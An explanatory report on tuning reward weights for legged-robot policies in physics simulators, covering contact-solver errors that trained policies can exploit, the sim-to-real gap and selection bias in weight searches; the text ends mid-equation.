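# Robot reward weights tuned in simulation that exploit physics errors and fail on hardware

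## What are reward weights, and how does a policy get from a simulator to a robot?

Engineers train controllers for many walking robots in a physics simulator, a program that computes how bodies, joints and contacts behave, and then copy them onto the real robots. A controller can fail on the real robot even when the simulated motion looked good. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) used the same simulator but different rewards to train two controllers to make a four-legged robot run at 2 metres per second. In simulation, the first averaged 1.83 m/s and the second 1.70 m/s. On the real robot, the first made it fall forward at the start line, while the second ran at 1.21 m/s.

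A controller of this kind is called a policy. It is a learned function, nearly always a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to motor commands. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, 2026) describes a typical policy for the Unitree Go1, the commercial robot dog that Ma and colleagues also used. During training, it takes in 48 numbers fifty times a second, including body velocity, tilt, joint angles and the user's speed command, and outputs 12 target positions, one for each motor.

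Reinforcement learning is the method that sets the numbers inside the network. The policy starts out close to random. The algorithm tries variations on its actions, scores every moment of the resulting motion with a number called the reward, and shifts the network towards actions that brought more reward than expected. It aims at the return, which is the reward added up over time with later moments discounted:

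G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Dowdy and Chagas Vaz set the discount factor γ to 0.99. At fifty steps a second, a reward two seconds away counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

The reward at each moment is usually a weighted sum:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ = Σ wᵢrᵢ

Each rᵢ is a reward term, one measured quantity such as the error in forward speed, and wᵢ is its weight, the coefficient that sets how much the term counts. A term with a negative weight is a penalty term. Software packages follow the formula literally. In mjlab, a robot-learning framework, an engineer registers each term as a function with a weight, and the program adds up the results at every step, as the documentation page mjlab's *Rewards* explains. (Engineers also use "weights" for the internal numbers of a neural network. Training adjusts those automatically, whereas a person normally picks the reward weights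 beforehand.)

Adding the terms together is a convention, and some rewards combine them differently. The reward used to train Ma and colleagues' slower, sturdier quadruped multiplies its five components, so a very bad posture cancels the credit for speed.

### A published reward table

Dowdy and Chagas Vaz list 19 terms for the Go1, 5 with positive weights and 14 penalties. Eight of them appear below with the behaviour each one favours.

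| Term | Measured quantity | Weight | Behaviour it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity | exp(−‖target velocity − actual velocity‖) | 5.0 | Moving at the commanded speed, with full credit at zero error |
| Gait | Product of foot-timing scores | 10.0 | Stepping in a regular pattern, some feet together and others out of step |
| Feet air time | Σ (time in air − 0.175 s) | 5.0 | Taking proper steps instead of shuffling |
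| Action smoothness | Change in command since the last step | −1.5 | Steady motor commands |
| Foot slippage | Foot speed while in contact | −1.0 | Keeping a planted foot still |
| Foot force | Σ (force on foot)² | −0.00002 | Landing softly |
| Thigh contact | Contact at any of the four thighs | −10.0 | Keeping the upper legs off the ground |
| Joint position limit | Number of joints at or past their limit | −100.0 | Staying away from the mechanical stops |

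The terms have different units, so their weights can't be read as a ranking of importance. A foot that presses down with 100 newtons has a squared force of 10,000, which the tiny weight reduces to a penalty of 0.2, while perfect speed tracking earns 5. Some terms in such a table were added because of failures in earlier runs. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz added the weight of −100, which applies to an event that should never happen, after earlier policies had driven joints to their limits for a single time step. They added the penalties on thigh and calf contact after calves had scraped the ground during backward walking.

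In principle, only the ratios between weights matter, since multiplying every weight by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. *HORIZON* (2026) gives speed tracking a weight of 1.25 and the squared change in command a weight of −0.02. A human-written reward for the Go1, reprinted by Ma and colleagues, uses 0.02 and −0.0002 for the corresponding terms. The *HORIZON* weights are about 60 to 100 times larger in magnitude, but the ratios of speed to smoothness are of the same order, roughly 60 to 1 in *HORIZON* and 100 to 1 in the Go1 reward.

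### The tuning loop

Designers set reward weights by trial and error rather than deriving them from first principles. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the usual procedure as a loop in which the designer proposes a reward, trains a policy on it, evaluates the behaviour and revises the reward. The paper notes that people in the field jokingly call this "graduate student descent". Kyle Morgenstein, who trains legged robots at the University of Texas at Austin, called reward tuning "an art and not a science" in a webinar for practitioners.

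The loop starts with a set of reward terms and a first guess at their weights, often borrowed from an earlier robot. Training then runs thousands of simulated copies of the robot in parallel. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz used 4,096 copies on one graphics card and needed about three hours. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) cut the training time for a two-legged robot to 15 minutes, also on one card. Both runs use a very large amount of simulated experience. In *TactileStep* (2026), each update of the humanoid's network uses 24 steps from each of 2,048 copies, so the 50,000 updates in training use about 2.5 billion steps.

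After training, the engineer watches the motion and checks the logged value of each reward term. If the feet drag, the engineer raises the weight on foot clearance, and if the legs shake, the penalty on abrupt commands. These adjustments interact. Morgenstein advises large positive weights for the task and much smaller penalties, because the policy then learns most of the movement before refining it. He also lets training run two to five times longer than the total reward seems to require, since the small penalties take that long to smooth the motion. He warns against a reward that is negative on balance, because if every second alive reduces the total reward, the policy does best by falling over and ending the episode.

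In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) handed much of the experimental loop to an AI agent, which edited weights, launched training runs and read the results for a simulated quadruped over more than 70 experiments. One batch of aggressive penalties produced policies that collapsed immediately, with the robot's body on the ground in every episode, and the agent had to reduce the penalties to moderate values. Automated reward design like this still depends heavily on weights. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which compares systems that use language models to write rewards, suggests that returns diminish after the early rounds because later rounds mostly retune coefficients.

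Most passes through the inner loop don't involve a robot. In the last step, deployment, the engineer copies the policy to the robot, usually without further training, and tests it. Seo and colleagues describe a second, outer loop, in which someone finds a mismatch between the simulation and the hardware, corrects the simulation, and runs the whole pipeline again. They kept their reward under ten terms, where humanoid rewards have often had more than twenty, partly to leave fewer weights to tune on each pass through the outer loop.

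### Three measures of one policy

A policy that comes out of this process has at least three scores, and they need not agree.

Training maximizes the weighted return in simulation. This return depends on the weights, so it cannot be used to compare policies trained with different weights. For example, raising the weight on speed tracking increases the return even if the robot moves exactly as before. In an early round of Khandelwal and Gupta's project, heavier tracking weights raised the reward of one family of policies, but those policies still made no headway over rough terrain. Late in the project, the agent raised the tracking weights again, and the robot's velocity error did not fall below the best run's 0.263.

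That velocity error is an example of a task score in simulation, which measures how well the robot does what the engineer wants, independently of the reward weights. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) scores walking from 0 to 1. Each time step is scored by how closely the robot follows the commanded speed and turning rate, every time step after a fall scores zero, and the results are averaged over 96 episodes of 20 seconds. A good published policy scores 0.942, and a robot that stands still scores 0.069. Staying upright therefore adds very little to this score, although a training reward may weight it heavily.

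The task score on hardware applies the same kind of measurement to the real machine. Ma and colleagues marked out a 5-metre track and recorded forward speed and distance covered. They also state the designer's problem in a form that keeps the scores apart. Leaving out the choice of physics settings, it is to find the reward R that maximizes

F_real(π_R)

where π_R is the policy that training in simulation produces from R, and F_real is its task score on the robot. The learning algorithm never has access to F_real. It works only on R, in the simulator, and the engineer's choice of R is the link between the two.

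A fourth number, the weighted return on hardware, exists in principle but is seldom available. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) points out that simulated rewards often use information that the real robot cannot sense, such as exact collisions. Even a task score can fail to measure real success. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a simulated assembly task that counts as a success once a part reaches the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture.

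### The gap, and the usual ways of dealing with it

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and on hardware. Aljalbout and colleagues call this the performance gap and write it as |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J is the expected return of the policy π. They reserve "reality gap" for the difference between the simulated world and the real one. The distinction matters for tuning because the performance gap varies from policy to policy. The two quadruped policies in the opening example were trained in the same simulator, but one lost 1.83 m/s when transferred to the robot and the other lost 0.49 m/s. Changing the reward weights can therefore widen or narrow the performance gap even when the simulator stays the same.

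Domain randomization trains a policy in many simulated worlds, with physical parameters drawn from chosen ranges, so that the policy cannot rely on any single set of values. For the Go1, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz drew foot friction from 0.4 to 1.1, scaled the mass of the robot's parts by factors from 0.8 to 1.3, and pushed the simulated robot every 10 to 15 seconds. The real robot later stumbled but stayed upright through three kicks of increasing force.

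In system identification, engineers measure the real robot and set the simulator's parameters to match. These parameters include friction and mass, but Aljalbout and colleagues note that control frequency and delays also need matching. Where no simple parameter describes the hardware, engineers can use a fitted model instead. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz recorded the Go1's joints in use and trained a small network to predict the torque that its motors deliver. They report serious trouble with transfer before they added the network.

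A sim-to-sim test takes a policy trained in one simulator and runs it in another without retraining. It costs little and puts no machine at risk. Singh trained policies for a quadruped called ANYmal D in simulators that were themselves neural networks, then ran the policies in a model built with MuJoCo, a conventional physics engine. Singh had fine-tuned 18 copies of one published simulator on data from the MuJoCo model. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original did, over both one step and eight steps, but 13 of them still produced policies that failed. Singh ran nothing on a real robot, so the results are evidence only about disagreement between simulators, but they suggest that making a simulator more accurate over short ranges does not guarantee a usable policy.

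### Exploits and ordinary errors

Every simulator only approximates real physics. A simulation artifact is behaviour that results from these approximations and does not occur on the real robot, such as two solid bodies overlapping or a planted foot sliding when friction should hold it. An exploit is behaviour that earns reward because of such an artifact.

An ordinary modelling error also lowers performance on hardware, but training did not favour behaviour that relies on it. For example, battery voltage drops under load, which cuts the torque available to the motors, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators rarely model this. A policy trained without this effect may well run slower on the real robot, but its gait is still sensible.

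The same simulator flaw can either degrade a policy's performance on hardware or be exploited by the policy during training. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, most simulators model motors as delivering the commanded torque instantly. A policy with an ordinary walk will be somewhat sluggish on real motors. Another policy might keep its balance by rapidly chattering its commands, which works only because the simulated motors respond without delay, and training would have favoured the chatter because it earned more reward. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can do very well in simulation just by exploiting such inaccuracies. Retraining with the same reward weights and a corrected motor model can distinguish the two cases. The ordinary walk should return largely unchanged, while the chatter should disappear because it no longer earns reward.

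How often policies exploit simulator errors is less clear than some accounts imply. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) overstates the case in saying that a powerful learning algorithm will "inevitably" discover and exploit the tiniest inaccuracies, and in treating "reality gap" and "simulator exploitation" as two names for one phenomenon. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's Go1 policy transferred directly from an imperfect simulator to gravel, sand and slopes. A policy can also lose some speed on hardware because the battery's voltage drops, which is a reality gap but not exploitation.

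An exploit also differs from a loophole in the reward itself, which exists even when the physics is correct. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that in the walking task of HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks, a scripted robot could earn a high reward by hopping along while facing backwards. Better physics would not remove that behaviour, because it would earn a high reward in any simulator where a robot can hop.

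## Which errors in simulated contact can a policy profit from?

Popular simulators compute a robot's motion through the air in much the same way and differ mainly in how they handle contact. In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) assumed that motion without contact was identical in the three simulators they compared, and studied only the collisions. A walking robot touches the ground several times a second, so its policy has many chances during training to benefit from errors in simulated contact.

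### Three laws of rigid contact

Most robot simulators start by treating bodies as perfectly rigid. In *Contact Models in Robotics*, Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) set out the three laws that a rigid contact with friction should obey. For one contact point, let d be the gap between the surfaces (negative if they overlap), vₙ the speed at which they separate and vₜ the velocity at which they slip past each other. The normal force fₙ pushes the bodies apart, and the friction force fₜ acts along the surface.

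The Signorini condition covers the normal direction. Bodies can't overlap, a contact can push but not pull, and it pushes only when the surfaces touch:

0 ≤ fₙ ⊥ d ≥ 0

The symbol ⊥ means that the product of the two quantities is zero, so a gap and a force cannot occur together. A simulator advances in time steps of length Δt, so it applies the condition to the gap it predicts for the end of the step, replacing d with d/Δt + vₙ.

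Coulomb's law limits friction to a fixed fraction of the normal force, where μ is the friction coefficient:

‖fₜ‖ ≤ μfₙ

A foot that presses down with 100 newtons on ground with a friction coefficient of μ = 0.8 can resist a sideways push of up to 80 newtons. In three dimensions, the permitted forces fill a cone around the surface normal.

The maximum dissipation principle sets the direction of friction. When a contact slides, friction points straight against the slip and removes as much energy as Coulomb's law allows:

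fₜ = −μfₙ vₜ/‖vₜ‖

Under these laws a contact separates, sticks or slides. Which one happens depends on the forces being solved for, so the contact solver can't be told in advance, and each contact affects the others through the robot's body. The combined problem is nonconvex. Beker, Geist and colleagues point out in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) that no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time, and that it can have several solutions or, for bodies wedged between opposing surfaces, none. Simulators built for speed therefore use modified versions of these laws.

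### What each solver family gives up

One family of physics engines replaces the round friction cone with a pyramid, typically with four faces, which turns the task into a linear complementarity problem. The Signorini condition still holds, but friction now depends on direction. Le Lidec and colleagues place Bullet, PhysX, ODE and DART in this family. NVIDIA's PhysX is the engine used in Isaac Gym, where much recent robot learning took place, and in its successor, Isaac Lab.

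These engines often don't fully solve even the simplified problem. They sweep through the contacts one at a time, adjusting each force while holding the others fixed. Acosta and colleagues describe how Bullet may stop at a maximum number of sweeps and return whatever forces it has reached. It then relies on a spring-like correction to keep the bodies apart.

Another family keeps the round cone and drops a term from the equations to make the problem convex. Convex problems can be solved quickly and reliably, but the relaxed equations violate the Signorini condition whenever a contact slides. MuJoCo and SAP, a newer solver in the simulator Drake, both use this relaxation. They also add some softness, called regularization, to every contact, which guarantees a unique solution. Le Lidec and colleagues find no physical justification for how MuJoCo sets the softness and call it a numerical trick,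 but they consider Drake's choice more physical.

In compliant or penalty contact, the solver computes the force directly from the overlap, as if a spring and damper sat between the bodies. For example, Drake's older solver, TAMSI, sets the normal force to k(1 + bδ̇)δ, or to zero if that is negative, where δ is the overlap depth, k the stiffness and b the damping. Overlap is part of the model because there is no force without it.

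| Formulation | What it preserves | Typical artifact | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (nonlinear complementarity) | All three laws | None from the contact law, but hard to solve | Kamino, Simple |
| Friction pyramid | Signorini condition | Friction depends on direction | Bullet, PhysX, ODE, DART |
| Convex relaxation with softness | Friction cone | Lift-off when sliding, creep, overlap under load | MuJoCo, Drake (SAP) |
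| RaiSim's own law | Signorini condition, Coulomb's law | Friction not exactly opposite to slip | RaiSim |
| Penalty spring | No law exactly | Overlap under load, creep | Drake (TAMSI) |

A simulator's name is no longer enough to determine which row applies. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of learned control for robot hands, notes that Isaac Lab now also offers a back end based on MuJoCo Warp, the GPU version of MuJoCo. Two experiments run in Isaac Lab may therefore have different contact errors. The survey recommends that papers state the back end and solver as well as the framework.

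### Interpenetration

In a compliant contact, the resting depth is the load divided by the stiffness. Take a 15 kg robot standing on two feet, with a contact stiffness of 20 kN/m at each foot. Each foot carries half the weight, about 74 newtons, and sinks

δ = 74 N ÷ 20,000 N/m ≈ 3.7 mm

into the floor. If the robot stamps with three times its weight, the depth triples to 11 mm. The depth therefore depends on a number someone chose, and the policy can increase it by pressing harder. The calculation doesn't carry over directly to MuJoCo, where the stiffness relates overlap to acceleration instead of force. An object resting there under gravity sinks to the same depth whatever its mass.

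Abuelsamen identifies two more causes of overlap. In some engines a body keeps part of its approach speed for one time step, so a foot descending at 1 m/s can end a 5 ms step up to 5 mm inside the ground. A solver that stops early also leaves some overlap, and leaves more when a heavy body presses on a light one. Le Lidec and colleagues stacked a 1,000 kg cube on a 1 g cube, and the solvers that treat contacts one at a time failed to converge. A robot hand holding a light object poses a milder version of the same problem. No study in Abuelsamen's survey measured which of the three causes matters most in a grasp.

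Simulators often wrap an object in a simpler convex shape for collisions, which fills its hollows with invisible solid material. A policy could learn to push against a surface that the real object doesn't have. Collision detection can also produce wrong contact points, which a better contact solver can't repair. Beker and colleagues cite a comparison by Erleben of eight methods for generating contact points, none of which was correct in every test case.

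Overlap between the simulated hand and an object helps a grasping policy when it holds an object that friction alone would drop. Abuelsamen quotes *D-Grasp*, a method for learned grasping, as observing that starting from a deeply penetrating grasp can raise the success rate, because the object gets entangled in the hand and can't fall. In a study of handover between robots, the 94% total success rate included cases in which the simulator failed to resolve a collision and the object passed through the giver's hand. A walking policy might also benefit on stairs, where a foot that sinks into the edge of a step gains a foothold that a real foot would not have.

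Researchers rarely check how far a simulated hand sinks into the object it holds. Abuelsamen examined 113 papers on learned control of robot hands and found none that reported this depth as measured in the physics the policy ran in. *D-Grasp* comes closest. It reports zero penetration inside its simulator, then gives an overlap volume re-measured from a single frame on more detailed shapes, without running the physics. Other papers measure overlap in the reference grasps they start from, but not in the motion the policy produced.

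A negative finding like this depends on how thoroughly the data were extracted from the papers. Abuelsamen used a language model to help with the extraction, and earlier checks of other fields, such as trial counts, had found many missed values. For penetration, Abuelsamen checked the original text and code of 25 papers, drawn at random from the 85 recorded as not addressing it, and found no missed measurements. Statistically, up to 8 of the 85 papers could still contain one.

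One of NVIDIA's benchmark tasks already computes interpenetration in every simulated copy and reduces the reward as it grows, but the paper that introduced Isaac Gym never mentions penetration. Without these measurements, readers can't tell which grasping policies exploit overlap, though their absence doesn't show that most policies do.

### Force across a gap

The convex relaxation produces an error in the opposite direction. At a sliding contact, the relaxed equations require

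d/Δt + vₙ = μ‖vₜ‖

where the exact laws would require zero on the right. During steady sliding the body neither rises nor falls, so vₙ = 0 and

d = Δt · μ · ‖vₜ‖

With a time step of 5 ms, a friction coefficient of 0.8 and a slip speed of 1 m/s, the simulated foot slides 4 mm above the floor while the floor still supports it. Friction still acts on the foot, but the gap lets it carry weight while passing over small bumps that would catch a real foot.

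The gap can also interfere with the reward. Suppose a penalty on foot slip applies only during contact, and the program detects contact by checking whether the shapes touch. A foot floating 4 mm above the ground can then slide without penalty. A check based on contact force would detect the contact.

Le Lidec and colleagues dragged a simulated cube across a plane with a steadily growing force and compared the relaxed model with an exact one run at a very small time step. The error in the cube's path grew in proportion to the relaxed model's time step, as the formula predicts. Changing the time step is therefore a possible test for exploits. Le Lidec and colleagues also say that researchers still disagree about whether the effect matters in robotics.

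Abuelsamen quotes a remark from the paper on Drake's SAP solver that the effect "unfortunately does not go away" as the time step shrinks. This seems to contradict the equation above, in which the gap shrinks with Δt. A likely explanation is that a soft contact corrects a gap over a fixed time rather than within a single step. Once Δt is shorter than that fixed time, the fixed time would replace it in the equation, and the gap would stop shrinking.

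### Creep and direction-dependent friction

Real dry friction can hold a parked car on a slope indefinitely, but the softness in a regularized solver removes this kind of friction. Beker and colleagues show that in such a model, a contact with no velocity or acceleration produces no sideways force. A contact under a steady sideways load therefore creeps at the speed that produces the force needed to resist the load. In their example, a pen held between two fingers slides slowly downwards however hard the fingers press. MuJoCo has an optional extra pass to suppress slip, but Abuelsamen reports that MuJoCo Warp does not support it.

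Creep lets a legged robot move feet that should be planted. A policy could turn the body or correct its stance without lifting a leg, which saves effort and avoids the risk of balancing on fewer feet. Creep can be too slow for a slip penalty to matter. A foot creeping at 5 mm/s travels 10 cm in a 20-second episode. The slip penalty in Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's reward for the Go1 has a weight of −1.0, so it would subtract only 0.005 per time step for this foot, while good speed tracking can add as much as 5.

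With a four-sided friction pyramid, the solver limits friction separately along two axes, to μfₙ on each. Friction along the diagonals can therefore reach √2μfₙ, about 41% more than Coulomb's law allows. In those directions, ground with a nominal friction coefficient of 0.8 behaves like ground with a coefficient of 1.13. A policy that learned to push off diagonally to the pyramid's axes would have more grip in simulation than on a real floor of the same material.

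The friction force also points in the wrong direction during sliding. Real friction slows a sliding block along a straight line. Under the pyramid, friction reduces speed along both axes at the same rate, so the smaller component reaches zero first and the path bends towards the other axis. Le Lidec and colleagues show a cube drifting sideways after being launched straight across a plane. A gait with sliding feet could use this force to steer. Adding more faces to the pyramid reduces the error but requires more computation.

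When an object rests on several points, many combinations of contact forces produce the same motion. Solvers that work through the contacts one at a time can also return a combination that stretches or squeezes the object for no physical reason. In Le Lidec and colleagues' tests on a cube at rest, the contact points pulled against one another although nothing outside was stretching the cube. These forces didn't affect the cube's motion, but they would still change a reward term based on contact forces. Training could then favour a stance because the solver computes lower forces for it.

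### Energy that the robot did not supply

When two simulated bodies overlap, the solver pushes them apart, which can add energy. Suppose a robot's feet are 4 mm deep in the floor and the solver removes the whole overlap in one 5 ms step. The feet then move upwards at 0.004 ÷ 0.005 = 0.8 m/s. If the rest of the robot moves with them, it coasts upwards by v²/2g, or about 3.3 cm, without any work from the motors. Beker and colleagues warn that correcting overlap in a single step can cause large velocities and jitter. ODE and Bullet therefore let the user choose what fraction of the overlap to remove in each step. Removing half gives 0.4 m/s and a rise of about 8 mm.

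The size of the gain depends on how the overlap arose. A foot that hits the ground at speed v can travel at most vΔt into it before the solver reacts, and a one-step correction then sends it back out at no more than v. The error can therefore turn a landing with no bounce into one that returns all the impact speed, which is already a large advantage for a hopping robot. Real impacts lose most of their speed; the acrylic cube in Acosta and colleagues' experiments kept about an eighth. Deeper overlaps, such as when strong motors force two limbs together, can return more speed than the impact had.

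A spring-like floor can also store energy and give it back. In the 15 kg example, each foot sinks 11 mm into a floor with a stiffness of 20 kN/m, which stores about 1.2 joules per foot. The energy from both feet could lift the robot about 1.7 cm. Contact damping reduces this, so the benefit again depends on parameters that somebody chose.

The convex relaxation adds energy by another route. When a sliding foot first touches the floor, the relaxed equations make it rise at μ‖vₜ‖ while the normal force is still pushing. The power at the contact is then

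fₙvₙ + fₜ·vₜ = μfₙ‖vₜ‖ − μfₙ‖vₜ‖ = 0

so the normal force puts back exactly what friction takes out. On a real fixed floor the normal force does no work, and sliding always costs energy. The balance lasts only until the foot reaches its floating height, but a gait made of short, sliding touches could spend much of its time in that phase. In a test with a sliding cube, Le Lidec and colleagues compared the energy in each model with the exact analytical result. The relaxed model deviated clearly, RaiSim's law dissipated less energy than it should, and only the exact formulation matched closely.

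The time step can determine whether a simulated task is possible. Abuelsamen describes an older comparison by Erez and colleagues, who closed a simulated hand around a capsule and looked for the largest time step at which each of four engines still held it. These time steps differed by a factor of 500, from tens of microseconds to milliseconds, and MuJoCo's was the largest. Erez and colleagues had also written MuJoCo, and they used simple shapes that may not have suited the engines designed for games.

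### How much the choice of solver matters for walking

Several of these errors appear only when feet slide, so their effect depends on the gait and the ground. Le Lidec and colleagues tested this on a simulated Solo-12, a small four-legged robot. They rewrote the main contact solvers in one program, so that other simulator differences couldn't affect the result, and ran the same walking controller with each solver. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the robot reached its target speed almost equally well with all of them. On bumpy ground with a roughness of 10 cm and a friction coefficient of 0.3, the speeds soon diverged, and those produced by the convex relaxation and RaiSim's law differed clearly from those produced by the exact formulation.

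The result suggests that a gait with firmly planted feet is fairly safe from errors at sliding contacts. However, the solver for the exact formulation sometimes failed to converge on the rough ground, so the standard of comparison was imperfect. The controller was also a planner that recomputed its motion as it went. A policy trained for millions of steps on a reward that sliding could increase may slide on ground where such a planner would not.

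Contact errors matter more in grasping, because a hand makes many contacts at once, holds them for a long time and works close to the limit of friction. Abuelsamen cites a set of two-handed grasps that succeeded 54% of the time in Isaac Gym. Other researchers ran the same grasps in MuJoCo with a lower friction coefficient and got half that rate, with overlaps of more than a centimetre. They changed both the friction and the simulator, so the drop can't be attributed to the solver alone.

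### Impacts

Acosta and colleagues compared the simulators Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet with real collisions. Their main data set is 550 tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. For each simulator, they searched for the friction, stiffness and damping values that best reproduced the recorded paths, starting each simulation from the real cube's initial state. The Drake results come from the older TAMSI solver.

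| Simulator | Mean position error (% of cube width) | Mean rotation error | Best-fitting friction coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5 | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 14.9 | 16.5° | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1 | 21.7° | 0.22 |

These are good results for a chaotic motion, although fitting and scoring used the same tosses. The friction values are more worrying. A tilt test on the real cube gave a friction coefficient of 0.18, but each simulator needed a different value to match the same motion. The fitted value evidently compensates for other errors in the contact model, so an engineer who enters the measured friction may get a less accurate simulation.

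Drake and Bullet produced too little bounce, and in some tosses the simulated cube slid where the real one bounced and settled on another face. In MuJoCo the cube bounced more, but its impacts were softer and lasted longer, and it sank deeper into the table. Acosta and colleagues had also wanted to include Isaac Gym, but at the time it did not let users change the softness of contacts, and without that its accuracy on these data was quite poor.

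A policy that is penalized for hard landings can benefit when the simulator makes impacts too soft. Rewards for legged robots often penalize the square of the force on each foot. If the simulator spreads a landing over twice as many time steps, the force halves, its square falls to a quarter, and the total penalty over the landing halves. The policy can then land harder than the designer intended and still score well. On hardware, the robot loses the same momentum in less time, so the force on the leg is larger.

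The second data set contains 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. Acosta and colleagues fed the measured motor torques into Drake and MuJoCo and compared the motion in the 50 milliseconds around landing. Both simulators reproduced the vertical motion of the pelvis well over a wide range of stiffness and damping values. They did worse when Cassie landed on the rear of its feet, because the simulated robot twisted more than the real one. A simulated contact point can't resist twisting the way a real foot does by touching the ground over an area.

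Acosta and colleagues conclude that simulators capture most of the motion and that engineers do not need to identify contact parameters in great detail. This is reassuring for ordinary landings, but they tested motions that nobody had optimized against the simulator. Good average accuracy on such motions is weak evidence of accuracy on the rare ones that training could select because the simulator gets them wrong.

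*CLASH* (2026) provides some evidence that impact errors affect whether policies transfer to hardware. He, Guo and colleagues trained a small neural network on 100,000 collisions simulated in MuJoCo, adjusted it with about ten real ones, and used it in place of MuJoCo's own collision calculation. They tested policies on a robot arm that had to push a block to a target by striking it repeatedly. On hardware, the policy trained in the corrected simulator succeeded twice as often as one trained in the original. The experiment doesn't show whether the original policy had exploited errors in the simulated collisions or had merely aimed with a wrong model, since either would lower its success rate.

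### Motors and links

Some artifacts come from the motor model rather than from contact. Some simulators assume that motors respond instantly and also leave out part of their mechanics. Acosta and colleagues excluded Bullet from the Cassie tests because it did not natively model the inertia that motors and gearboxes add at the joints, which strongly affects how that robot moves. In simulation, a policy trained without this inertia can reverse a leg faster than the real robot can.

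Simulated links are usually perfectly rigid, but real ones bend, so a policy can come to depend on placing a fingertip or a foot at the exact position calculated from the joint angles. Abuelsamen reports that MuJoCo Playground, which presents a collection of robot-learning tasks, attributes failures of its policy on the LEAP robot hand to flexing in the low-cost hardware, but does not measure the flexing.

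## Why does tuning weights on simulated results favour exploits?

Tuning a reward involves two searches, one inside the other. Training is the inner search. For a given set of weights w, it looks for the policy π_w with the highest weighted return in the simulator. The outer search runs over the weights themselves. An engineer or a program trains a policy for each of several settings and keeps the setting whose policy looks or scores best:

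w* = arg max F_sim(π_w)

Here F_sim is the task score in simulation, and "arg max" means the value of w that makes it largest. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* traces this formulation to a 2009 paper by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto, which distinguished the reward used to train an agent from the "fitness" score its designer uses to judge the result. This separation guards against a badly chosen reward as long as the fitness score is sound. In robot tuning, the reward and the fitness score usually come from the same simulator. A gait that gains speed from an error in how the simulator models contact therefore gets a higher return in training and a higher task score when the engineer compares settings.

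### How large the outer search gets

In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) automated the outer search. A language model wrote 16 reward functions, a policy was trained on each in Isaac Gym, and the model then wrote 16 variations on the one with the best task score. Each run lasted five rounds, with five runs per task, so a task could involve up to 400 candidate rewards. Before reporting a final reward's score, they trained five new policies on it, which removes much of the luck. But they trained these policies in the same simulator, so any advantage gained from its errors would have recurred each time.

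People who tune weights by hand search less widely but in the same way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), eight author teams described their process. All eight had written a linear reward and then adjusted its weights or terms by hand until the policy satisfied them. Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2025) complain in *GeCCo* that learned control of four-legged robots needs this tuning again for every new problem.

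Further selection often happens within a single training run. Engineers save copies of the network as it learns, and may keep the one with the highest reward instead of the last. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices for automated reward search, and keeping the highest-reward copy was one of only four that clearly helped. The scores were all simulated, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to a robot.

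In *DrEureka*, published a year after *Eureka* by much of the same team, Ma and colleagues point out that the earlier method implicitly treats the training simulator as the place where the robot will work. A policy can often raise its simulated score by over-exerting the motors or moving unnaturally, so the search tends to favour rewards without safety terms such as a torque penalty. They therefore asked the language model for safety terms from the start. The two Go1 policies at the beginning of this report came from a comparison in that paper. Choosing between them by simulated speed would have meant taking the one that fell at the start line. A single pair can't establish a general rule, and the fall may not have involved a simulation artifact.

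### The best of sixteen

Picking the highest of several imperfect scores produces an overestimate even when nothing is exploitable. Suppose an engineer tries 16 weight settings that would all perform equally well on the robot, and each simulated score contains an independent, normally distributed error. The setting with the most favourable error wins. *Expected values of normal order statistics* tabulates the expected size of that error in standard deviations.

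| Settings compared | Expected error of the best one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 16 | 1.77 |
| 39 | 2.15 |

If every setting has a real score of 0.80 and measured scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 16 will score about 0.89 on average. The best of 400 independent candidates would score about 0.95, or 3 standard deviations above the real score. This estimate applies only roughly to *Eureka*, because its later candidates were revisions of earlier ones and the candidates differed widely in quality.

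Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect for business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, which they confirmed in a later correction to their numbers. If real quality varies as much as the error does across the same 16 settings, the winner leads the average by 1.77 × √2 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations of the error, and half of that lead is real. If real quality varies three times as much as the error, the winner's expected error falls to about 0.56 standard deviations.

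*Valuing Winners* (2026), on selection in randomized experiments, distinguishes overestimating the winner from choosing the wrong option, which it calls regret. In the example with equal settings, the engineer overestimates the chosen setting but loses nothing, since any other would have done as well. Exploits also cause regret, because the search chooses them over a setting that would have worked.

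The difference lies in what the error consists of. The simulated score of setting i can be written as

Sᵢ = Tᵢ + Bᵢ + Nᵢ

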